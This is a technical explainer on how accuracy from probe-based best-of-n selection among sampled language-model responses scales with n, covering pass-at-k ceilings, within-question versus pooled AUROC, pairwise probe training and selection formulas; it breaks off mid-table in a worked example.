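# How probe-selected accuracy scales with the number of sampled responses

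## Sampling many responses and measuring what a probe recovers

A language model can give different responses to the same question, some of which may be correct and others wrong, so a system that samples several and chooses well will be right more often than one that answers once. One way to choose that takes little compute is to use a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a response is correct. The system samples n responses, scores each with the probe, and returns the one with the highest score. Its accuracy depends on whether any of the n responses is correct and on whether the probe ranks a correct one first. Both factors change as n grows, possibly in different ways.

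Researchers call the general scheme best-of-n selection. Most of their experiments at large n use scorers other than probes, such as reward models (language models trained to grade responses), language models prompted to judge responses, and majority votes over the final answers. Their findings about selection apply to probes only by analogy, but the growth of the ceiling and the arithmetic of estimation are the same for every scorer.

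### Samples, hidden states and scores

A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one fixed response. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has adjusted them. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled solutions to mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.6, while Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each factual question at a temperature of 1. Curves from different temperatures are not directly comparable, because temperature affects both how varied the responses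 are and how good each one is.

As the model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a vector called the hidden state. A 200-token response from a model with 32 layers yields 6,400 of these vectors, and the experimenter has to decide which ones the probe will use. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) chose the layer by testing on validation data. They found the strongest signal at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer token raised its pooled AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for the model Mistral-7b-instruct. Pooled AUROC is the chance that a random correct response outscores a random wrong one, with responses to all questions mixed together. A hidden state from the end of the question can't help choose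 among the n responses to it, because it comes before the response and is the same for all of them.

Training needs responses with known labels. Orgad and colleagues compared each response with a reference answer and labelled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, mostly by automatic rules; Gekhman and colleagues gave the comparison to a language model acting as judge. A logistic probe then computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

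where h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights, b a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting looks for the w and b that minimise cross-entropy, a loss of −log(score) on each correct response and −log(1 − score) on each wrong one, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) writes out a probe of this form, with standardised hidden states and an extra penalty on large weights. Its target is a different one (whether a hidden state taken from a reasoning run, and patched into a run without reasoning, recovers the answer), but one of its precautions applies to any probe. States from the same reasoning chain resemble each other, so the training and test data must come from different questions. The paper also balances the two classes in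 training. After balancing, a score of 0.5 no longer stands for an even chance of being correct, though this does little harm to selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a small test of the whole procedure on a model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. A correctness probe scored four complete answers per question. On 39 held-out questions whose answers included both correct and wrong ones, the top-scored answer was correct 34 times, compared with an expected 23.0 for random selection. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, was correct 35 times. The probe's improvement over chance therefore does not by itself show that the hidden states provided information that was not available from the text.

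### Four accuracies and a ratio

Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it answers each question once using greedy decoding. Single-sample accuracy is the average accuracy of one randomly sampled response, and it can be higher or lower than greedy accuracy. Pass-at-k, also called coverage, is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. No method of selecting among n responses can exceed pass-at-n, because it can't select a correct response when all n are wrong. Probe-selected accuracy is the accuracy of the response with the highest probe score among the n.

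An invented case with five questions and four samples each shows how they fit together.

| Question | Greedy response | Correct samples out of 4 | Top-scored sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 | correct |
| B | correct | 3 | correct |
| C | correct | 2 | correct |
| D | wrong | 1 | wrong |
| E | wrong | 0 | wrong |

Greedy accuracy is 60%. Ten of the twenty samples are correct, so single-sample accuracy is 50%. Pass-at-4 is 80%, since only question E has no correct sample, and probe-selected accuracy is 60%. The recovered share expresses how much of the available gain the probe has realised:

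recovered share = (probe-selected accuracy − baseline) / (pass-at-n − baseline)

The share is (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or one third, if the baseline is single-sample accuracy, and (60 − 60)/(80 − 60), or zero, if it is greedy accuracy. Both figures are correct, because the probe improves on a random draw but not on greedy decoding, which needs one response instead of four. A recovered share therefore means little unless the baseline is stated.

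Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the same ratio oracle-gap recovery and use single-sample accuracy as the baseline. Their selectors are language-model judges, not probes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, one attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0%, at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%, and the selected patch was correct for 76.4%. Selection therefore recovered 9.4 of the 12.0 points available, or 78.3%. The baseline came from a separate single run, and if that run had scored two points higher, the share would have been 74%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports pass-at-n minus selected accuracy, which needs no baseline. This gap is 2.6 points for the repair tasks and 20 points for the five invented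 questions.

### How fast the ceiling rises

If each sampled response to a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n responses are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. The ceiling for that question is the probability that at least one is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each extra draw multiplies the probability that all the responses are wrong by 1 − p. At p = 0.27, the ceiling with ten draws is 96%.

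The share of questions with at least one correct response rises far more slowly across a whole benchmark, because the questions differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

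An average can mislead this much when p varies widely between questions. Suppose p were 0.53 for half of the questions and 0.01 for the other half. The average would still be 27%, but ten draws would cover practically all of the first half and under a tenth of the second, about 55% in all. Most questions in the first half would need only one or two draws, while covering nearly all of the second half would take hundreds of draws per question.

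Pass-at-n is 1 minus the unsolved share, which is the average of (1 − p)^n over the questions. At large n, it depends mostly on the questions with p close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved that a power law in n appears when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. In the notation of *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), if the density of p near zero behaves like c·p^(α−1), the unsolved share falls as c·Γ(α)·n^(−α), where Γ(α) is a constant for a given α. If the questions are spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1, α is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten draws and 1% after a hundred. By comparison, a single question with p = 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten draws.

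Brown and colleagues measured such curves out to 10,000 samples per question. On the same MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) at 10,000. The unsolved share therefore fell from 39% at ten samples, based on Iyengar's figure from the same released samples, to 17% at 100 and under 2% at 10,000. Across five tasks in mathematics, formal proof and programming, coverage kept rising with the number of samples. It often followed the curve exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants, though the fit was visibly poor for some models. Weak models could make large proportional gains. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On the competitive programming problems of CodeContests, however, every Pythia model still had zero coverage at 10,000 samples.

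So the ceiling need not approach 100%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that it converges to the share of questions with p above zero, and note that a finite experiment cannot distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. On their repair tasks, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the ceiling only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The ceiling can be much lower for factual recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of their questions, so no selector, including a probe, could exceed about 44% accuracy.

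### One pool of responses for every n

Drawing fresh responses for every point on the accuracy curve would take a lot of compute and give noisy estimates. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give a formula that estimates the whole curve from one fixed pool of N responses per question. It calculates the probability that the highest-scoring response in a random subset of k responses from the pool is correct. They devised it for verifiers fine-tuned from language models, but it works for any score.

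Sort the pool from the highest score to the lowest, and let aᵢ be 1 if the response in position i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, counting positions from zero. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from N. Then

best-of-k = [sum over i from 0 to N − k of C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × aᵢ] / C(N, k)

The response in position i ranks highest in a subset of k responses exactly when the subset contains it and the other k − 1 members come from the N − i − 1 responses ranked below it. Averaging the result over questions gives one point on the curve.

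The paper's example has ten ranked responses with the correctness pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and k = 4. Of the 210 subsets of four, the first response ranks highest in 84, the third in 35, the fourth in 20 and the sixth in 4. The eighth is also correct, but only two responses rank below it, so it can't rank highest in any subset. The estimate is 143/210, or 68%. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the average, 50%, which is single-sample accuracy.

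If c of the N responses in the same pool are correct, pass-at-k is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), the estimator that Brown and colleagues use. In the example, 5 of the 210 four-response subsets contain no correct response, so pass-at-4 is 97.6%, and the probe recovers 38% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and pass-at-4. The best-of-k formula assumes that no two responses tie. Identical texts tie under a probe because their hidden states are identical, but they also share a label, so their order doesn't affect the result.

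The estimates become unreliable as k approaches N, because the top-scored response in the pool is selected in a fraction k/N of all subsets of size k. Hosseini and colleagues used pools of 128 for values of k up to 64. At k = 64, a single response has half the weight in each question's estimate. At k = N, it has all the weight, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

Averaging over many subsets does not remove the problem, because the subsets overlap. Two random subsets of size K share K²/N members on average. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) applies Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 result on such averages to show that the variance of the full average can be as large as K/N times the variance from one subset. With N = 128, averaging therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at least 32 when K = 4, and at least 2 when K = 64.

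The same weakness affects pass-at-k. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when k nears the number of trials, the variance is high enough to make rankings of models unstable. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) gives worst-case 95% margins for 128 samples and k = 32 of ±1.9 points on a benchmark of 500 problems and ±7.9 on one of 30. It recommends a pool of at least two to four times k. Those margins apply only to the ceiling. Probe-selected accuracy has additional noise because it depends on which response the probe scores highest as well as on how many are correct. The points on a curve also come from the same pool, so their errors are correlated, and a smooth dip at the right-hand end may come from a handful of high-scoring wrong responses.

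### When the share falls or the ceiling is too high

The denominator of the recovered share grows with n, so the share can fall even when the selected answers are no worse. Suppose that n rises from 4 to 16 for the five invented questions, that one of the new responses to question E is correct, and that the probe's top choices remain right on A, B and C and wrong on the other two. Probe-selected accuracy is still 60%, but pass-at-16 is 100%, so if single-sample accuracy stays near 50%, the recovered share drops from a third to a fifth. This also happens with real scorers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH, the most improved of the majority-vote and reward-model methods that Brown and colleagues tested went from 40.50% to 41.41%, yet its recovered share over the 27% baseline fell from about 24% to 20%. The ratio is also unstable when pass-at-n barely exceeds the baseline, because one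 question more or less can change it a lot, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

The ceiling itself may be too high, because graders usually check only the final answer. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass-at-10 of 94%. Lucky guesses are less likely in open-ended mathematics. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found over 90% of them valid. But the ceiling at large n depends on the questions that the model rarely solves, so the exceptions matter more than that average suggests. Among the problems with a solve rate of 10% or less, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, one was faulty, and the other three belonged to a problem whose answer key is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced the official answer to that problem in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller 8B model did and received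 credit for it.

Grading errors can also lower the measured ceiling. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems come with supposedly correct solutions that fail the problem's own tests. But repeated sampling amplifies false passes more, because one is enough to count a question as solved. A grader that passed 1% of wrong responses at random would show a pass-at-100 of 63% on questions the model never solves. Real graders tend to repeat the same mistake on the same answer, so the inflation is less regular. It still raises the denominator of the recovered share, and a probe is penalized for giving a low score to a bad solution whose final answer happens to be correct.

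## Why ranking answers to the same question matters more than overall probe accuracy

When a system returns the top-scored response to a question, only the order of the scores for that question matters. Researchers usually report a probe's pooled AUROC, which mixes the responses to all questions. A probe can do well on that measure just by giving high scores to every response on questions the model usually answers correctly.

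In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a probe gave a score of 0.665 to a response naming York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. Whether that score harms selection depends on the other responses to the question. The system returns Glasgow if one of them names Glasgow and scores 0.7, but it returns York if the best of them scores 0.6.

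### How easy questions raise the pooled figure

Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard questions correctly 10% of the time, and half of its questions are easy and half are hard. A probe scores every response to an easy question 0.9 and every response to a hard one 0.1. Nine in ten correct responses then come from easy questions, and nine in ten wrong responses come from hard ones. A random correct response outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time, so the pooled AUROC, which counts ties as half, is 0.90.

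This probe is useless for selection because it gives all responses to the same question the same score. Its within-question AUROC is therefore 0.5, and choosing by score is the same as choosing at random. Probe-selected accuracy stays at 50% for every n, even though pass-at-10 is 83%.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an exact formula for how the two kinds of comparison combine:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

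N_same is the number of pairs with one correct and one wrong response to the same question, and A_same is the fraction of those pairs in which the correct response scores higher. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs whose responses answer different questions. Same-question pairs are scarce in a large benchmark. With Q questions, m responses to each and a solve rate of p for each question, there are m² × (sum of p(1 − p)) same-question pairs. The total number of correct-wrong pairs is m²Q² × p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average solve rate. Since the average of p(1 − p) can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), same-question pairs make up at most 1/Q of the total. This limit is 0.1% for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and sampling more responses per question does not raise it.

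The paper tested scores based on the model's certainty about each token, not probes. One such score, the logit gap, had a ranking accuracy of 0.583 for same-question pairs, 0.801 for different-question pairs and 0.799 for all pairs pooled. Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of pairs on average, so even perfect same-question ranking would have raised the pooled accuracy by only about 0.004. Different-question ranking was better in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and in 47 of them the 95% interval for the difference was above zero.

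### What the within-question figure implies for two samples

With n = 2, the gain from selection follows directly from the within-question AUROC. Let p be the single-sample accuracy on a question and A the within-question AUROC. Two independent responses are both correct with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in those cases the choice makes no difference. With probability 2p(1 − p), one is correct and the other wrong, and the probe then selects the correct one with probability A. So

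probe-selected accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

A perfect selector has A = 1 and reaches p + p(1 − p), which is pass-at-2. Its gain over a single sample is p(1 − p), and the probe's gain is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so the probe achieves a share 2A − 1 of the possible gain. An AUROC of 0.5 gives no gain, 0.75 gives half of the possible gain, and a value below 0.5 makes selection worse than a random draw. The share doesn't depend on p, but the gain in percentage points does. It is largest at p = 0.5, where a perfect selector gains 25 points and a probe with A = 0.75 gains 12.5.

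Over a whole benchmark, both gains are averages over questions, so the recovered share is still 2A − 1 if A weights each question by p(1 − p). Questions that the model always or never answers correctly get no weight. A_same uses this weighting because it counts every correct–wrong pair equally, but many papers weight all questions equally when averaging within-question AUROC. The two averages can differ considerably. For example, if one question has p = 0.5 and A = 0.6 and another has p = 0.1 and A = 0.9, the equal-weight average is 0.75, which suggests a recovered share of 50%. The average weighted by p(1 − p) is 0.68, so the true share is 36%.

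Gekhman and colleagues use a related measure, K, the fraction of correct–wrong answer pairs for one question that a score ranks correctly. K counts each distinct answer once, regardless of how often the model gives it, and includes the reference answer even if sampling never produced it. A high K can therefore come with little gain in accuracy, as one of their examples shows. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The probe scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" (0.465) and "Volvo" (0.080), above all four wrong ones, so K was 1 even though every score was below 0.5. But because p is about 0.012, ranking two samples perfectly would raise accuracy on this question by only about 1.2 points.

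### Within-question results for a factual probe

Xi and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the two figures for a probe. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning has ended. Of the seven positions they compared, only this one gave stable results across models, datasets and temperatures, and it was always close to the best.

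The probe was trained on about 10,000 responses to TriviaQA training questions. Its layer and regularisation strength were chosen using only TriviaQA validation data, which led to layer 24 of 40 for Qwen and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral. The test sets were 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.6, sampling from the 20 most likely tokens within the top 95% of probability. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, and a human audit of 200 grades found one error.

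A question has a within-question AUROC only if its ten responses include both correct and wrong ones. The table gives the number of these mixed questions and Xi and colleagues' results. The last column is 2A − 1, where A is the probe's within-question AUROC.

| Model and dataset | Mixed questions | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, answer frequency | 2A − 1 |
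|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 49% |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 40% |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 17% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 12% |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 45% |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 34% |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 17% |
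| Ministral, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 11% |

The probe ranked responses to the same question better than chance on every dataset, but its within-question AUROC was always lower than its pooled AUROC. On TriviaQA, using Qwen's pooled AUROC of 0.948 as the within-question figure would predict that two samples recover 90% of the available gain, when they actually recover about half. The difference is largest on NQ-open, where the pooled AUROC is 0.826 but the within-question AUROC is 0.587, not much higher than on SimpleQA. Over all four datasets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, which corresponds to recovering 30% and 27% of the available gain with two samples. These conversions are approximate because the combined figures match an average that weights each mixed question equally.

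Qwen's ten responses included both correct and incorrect answers for only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. At n = 2, even a perfect choice between two of those responses would therefore add less than 7.5 points to single-sample accuracy.

Answer frequency, the share of the ten responses that give the same answer, ranked responses about as well as the probe did. It was slightly worse for Qwen overall (0.637 against 0.650) and better for Ministral (0.669 against 0.637). Xi and colleagues use this to explain why selecting by probe score nearly tied with majority voting up to n = 32. The probe is more practical in one respect, because it can score a single response, while answer frequency requires several.

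The reason for the low within-question figure is less clear. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units had almost the same pooled AUROC as the linear one (0.946 against 0.948 for Qwen on TriviaQA), but a pooled comparison can't show whether the hidden layer improved the ranking of responses to the same question. Part of the explanation may be that the training data had only about one response per question (roughly 10,000 responses to 10,000 questions), so the probe had almost no chance to learn from a correct and a wrong response to the same question.

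### The difference on other tasks

Pooling does not always inflate the figure this much. Iyengar studied 492 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 22 attempts each, all by the same software agent. The scorer was a language model that judged patches, rather than a probe, and the score was its probability of answering "yes". The AUROC was 0.75 within tasks and 0.79 pooled, which 2A − 1 converts to recovered shares of 50% and 58%. A task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with its solve rate, so part of the pooled figure came from recognising easy tasks.

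The within-question AUROC can be higher than the pooled one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. On puzzles from the two hardest levels, the pooled AUROC was 0.683 and the within-question AUROC was 0.740. The within-question figure comes from only 73 pairs and has a 95% interval of 0.636 to 0.831, so the difference may be noise. But telling questions apart does less to raise a probe's pooled AUROC when the questions are similarly difficult.

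### Training on answers to the same question

Ordinary training rewards a probe for distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. In the invented benchmark of easy and hard questions, a probe that gives every response a 50% chance of being correct has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A probe that uses only the question's difficulty can reduce the loss to 0.33, even though it can't rank responses to the same question.

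Gekhman and colleagues describe the same risk in terms of the model's knowledge. Among sampled answers, most correct ones come from questions where the model has the relevant knowledge, and most wrong ones come from questions where it doesn't. A probe may then learn to detect whether the model has that knowledge instead of whether a particular answer is correct. They did not test whether this happens, but designed their training set to avoid it. They kept questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding and used the greedy answer as the correct example. For each question, they then sampled 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes errors more likely, and picked one wrong answer at random. The final set had 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so a score based on the question alone could not separate the labels.

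This design allows another possible shortcut, because the correct example is always the greedy answer and the wrong one comes from high-temperature sampling. The probe could therefore learn to recognise answers to which the model assigns high probability. The results suggest that it learned more than that. In all 12 combinations of three models and four types of question, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability of the answer itself. On average, it beat the best of those scores by 40% in relative terms.

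A pairwise loss builds the comparison into the training objective. For a correct and a wrong response to the same question, the loss is

−log sigmoid(w·h_correct − w·h_wrong)

The pairwise loss is small when the correct response scores well above the wrong one. If the probe has weights w, and each hidden state is the sum of a part u that depends only on the question and a part r that depends on the response, the difference in scores is w·(u + r_correct) − w·(u + r_wrong) = w·(r_correct − r_wrong). Because u cancels, the probe can't reduce the loss by learning which questions are difficult. The constant b of an ordinary logistic probe also cancels, so the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. Another drawback is that only questions with both correct and wrong responses supply training pairs. At the rate Xi and colleagues observed for Qwen on TriviaQA, ten responses per question would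 leave about a quarter of the questions usable.

Yudin trained linear probes with RankNet, a loss of this type. The probes' inputs were the mean, standard deviation and final-token value of the hidden states across each response, taken at eight layers. A probe trained to classify single responses could have a higher cross-validated AUROC than the pairwise probe and still be worse at selecting responses. With four responses per TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selecting with the pairwise probe gave 56.4% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for majority voting.

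The benefit was smaller on the competition problems in MATH. The pairwise probe beat majority voting by 2.1 points with two responses and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points with four. With two responses, the votes either agree or tie, so majority voting does no better than picking a response at random. The 2.1-point gain is therefore an estimate of the average of p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

Centring, which subtracts from each hidden state the average over all attempts at the same problem, is a simpler way to remove the question's part. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses it in follow-up experiments on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. The probe direction is the average hidden state of successful attempts minus that of failed ones. Without centring, this direction partly reflects the difference between easy and hard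 problems, because more of the successes come from easy ones. Centring isn't needed at selection time, because it shifts every score for a question by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The paper's AUROC figures are probably somewhat too high, because it chose the best layer using the same scores that it reports.

Training on pairs does not guarantee that a probe will rank a model's own samples correctly. The looped-model study also trained pairwise probes, using candidate answers from public datasets. In mathematics and programming, many of the wrong candidates were made by corrupting correct ones. When the probes had to predict which of the model's own sampled answers were correct, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, at or below chance. That test covered only 16 questions, but it is a reason to take training pairs from the same model and sampling settings that the probe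 will be used on.

### Length and format as a rival explanation

Comparing responses to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not other visible features of the text. A wrong response may be longer than a correct one, or break off before giving an answer. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on surface features such as length, signs of hesitation and token probabilities. Its pooled AUROC for Qwen on TriviaQA was 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. Their within-question comparison does not include this classifier, so the probe's advantage could come mainly from recognising which questions the model can answer.

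The looped-model study compared responses to the same question. On the 73 pairs of early reasoning, the probe scored the correct response higher 74% of the time, and a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time. Much of the signal seemed to come from how soon a response would commit to an answer. Over all 237 pairs in that set, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response committed first and 52% of the time otherwise.

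The study's reranking test, with four complete answers per question, had a similar result. On the 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, and surface features such as length and format did so 35 times. A random draw would be expected to pick 23 correct answers, so the probe recovered (34 − 23)/(39 − 23), or 69%, of the possible gain over chance, and the surface features recovered 75%. Questions whose four answers were all correct or all wrong don't affect these percentages, because every method scores the same on them. The surface features did so well because 34 of the 39 questions had at least one response from which the grading program could not extract an answer, often because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 of those 34, avoiding such responses was enough to guarantee a correct choice.

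A second pool removed this shortcut. The author resampled until every question had four answers that the program could read, without looking at whether they were correct. On the 32 mixed questions in the held-out part of this pool, the probe was right 27 times and the surface features 24 times, with 20.7 expected by chance. The recovered shares were 56% and 29%. The hidden states' advantage comes from three questions, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −6 to +25 points, so the test does not establish whether the probe selects better than length and format do.

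## What the score distributions imply as n grows

With two samples, the gain from selection depends only on the single-sample accuracy p and the within-question AUROC. With more samples, it depends on how the scores of correct and wrong responses are distributed, and at large n it depends almost entirely on the few highest scores. Two probes with nearly the same AUROC can therefore perform alike at n = 2 and very differently at n = 64.

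The formulas below each describe a single question, and the accuracy on a benchmark is the average over its questions. They assume the n responses are drawn independently from the same model with the same settings. They hold for any scorer, but most of the measured examples come from reward models and language-model judges, not probes.

### Accepting responses above a threshold

The simplest selector accepts every response that scores above a fixed threshold and returns one of the accepted responses at random. Suppose it accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A response is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

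The selector rejects all n responses with probability (1 − s)^n, which counts as a failure. Otherwise it returns an accepted response, and a fraction a/s of accepted responses are correct. Its accuracy is therefore

S_n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar proves a more general version that covers several models sampled together. Accuracy under this rule can only rise with n, up to a limit of a/s, the precision of the accepted responses.

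If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 79%. Accuracy is 27% at n = 1, 64% at n = 4 and 77% at n = 8, and by n = 16 it is within about a tenth of a point of the ceiling. Pass-at-8 is 94%, so most of the errors at n = 8 come from false acceptances.

At n = 1, this selector is less accurate than no selector (27% against 30%), because it discards a tenth of the correct responses and has nothing to return instead. Iyengar measured the same effect with a language model that judged software patches. With one attempt per task, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. A fallback that returns one of the responses when none is accepted removes the loss. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a batch procedure that does this. In the example, about 4.5% of rejected responses are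 correct, so the fallback brings accuracy at n = 1 back to 30% and adds less than 0.2 points at n = 8.

The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the question is. The next table fixes t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and varies p. Pass-at-n tends to 100% in every row. The recovered share uses single-sample accuracy as the baseline.

| Single-sample accuracy p | Ceiling a/s | Recovered share at large n |
|---|---|---|
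| 90% | 99% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 1% | 8% | 7% |

Extra samples raise pass-at-n most on hard questions, but wrong responses outnumber correct ones on those questions, so a small rate of false acceptance lowers accuracy most there. This loss is limited at small n. Iyengar shows that S_n is at most nf below the accuracy of a selector that accepts the same correct responses and no wrong ones. With f = 0.001 and ten samples, the loss is at most one percentage point.

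A stricter threshold raises the accuracy ceiling if precision is higher among the top scores, but the selector then needs more samples to find an acceptable response. If each response passes with probability s, finding the first one that passes takes 1/s samples on average. That is about three samples in the example and 100 if s is 0.01.

### Returning the highest score

Top-score selection has no fixed threshold. The score needed to win rises with n, because each response has to beat more competitors. Let Y be the score of a random correct response, and let H(y) be the probability that a random response, correct or wrong, scores no higher than y. Any particular response is correct with probability p, and a correct response with score Y beats the other n − 1 with probability H(Y)^(n−1). Each of the n responses has the same chance of being a correct winner, so

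P_n = n × p × E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

where E is the average over Y. This version assumes that scores never tie.

At n = 1 the formula gives p, and at n = 2 it gives the earlier result, p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the within-question AUROC. If every correct response outscores every wrong one, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass-at-n.

The behaviour at large n follows from local precision, the fraction of responses at a given score that are correct. If g_c and g_w are the densities of the scores of correct and wrong responses, the local precision at score y is

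η(y) = p·g_c(y) / (p·g_c(y) + (1 − p)·g_w(y))

When the top score among the n responses is y, the selected response is correct with probability η(y). P_n is therefore the average of η over the distribution of the top score. As n grows, the top score moves towards the upper end of the score range, and P_n tends to the local precision at that end. Iyengar's proof requires that η converges to a limit there. If η keeps fluctuating, P_n need not converge.

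The average precision above the threshold limits the accuracy of the threshold rule, while the precision at the highest scores limits the accuracy of top-score selection. Precision at the highest scores is above that average if the probe becomes more reliable as its scores rise, and below it if the highest scores belong mainly to errors.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, express the same limit through the ROC curve. This curve plots the fraction of correct responses above a threshold against the fraction of wrong ones, as the threshold moves down from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is the area under it. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, the limit is

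mp / (mp + 1 − p)

The slope m is the ratio g_c/g_w at the top of the range. With p = 0.3, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 81%, and a slope of 1 gives 30%, which is no better than a random draw. If some correct responses outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%. The threshold rule has the same limits if the threshold rises towards the top of the range.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy can fall with n only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere. The slope increases where local precision drops as the score rises. Extra samples therefore never lower a probe's accuracy if, among the responses to one question, a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct.

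The comparison has to be between responses to the same question. In the earlier invented benchmark of easy and hard questions, precision rises with the score, yet accuracy stays at 50% for every n. So a curve of precision against score for a pooled test set can't predict how accurate selection will be at large n.

### A worked example with four score bins

Suppose that a probe sorts the responses to one question into four bins. The table gives the share of all responses in each bin.

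| Score bin | Correct | Wrong | Total | Local precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 87.5% |
| 4 (highest) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 25% |

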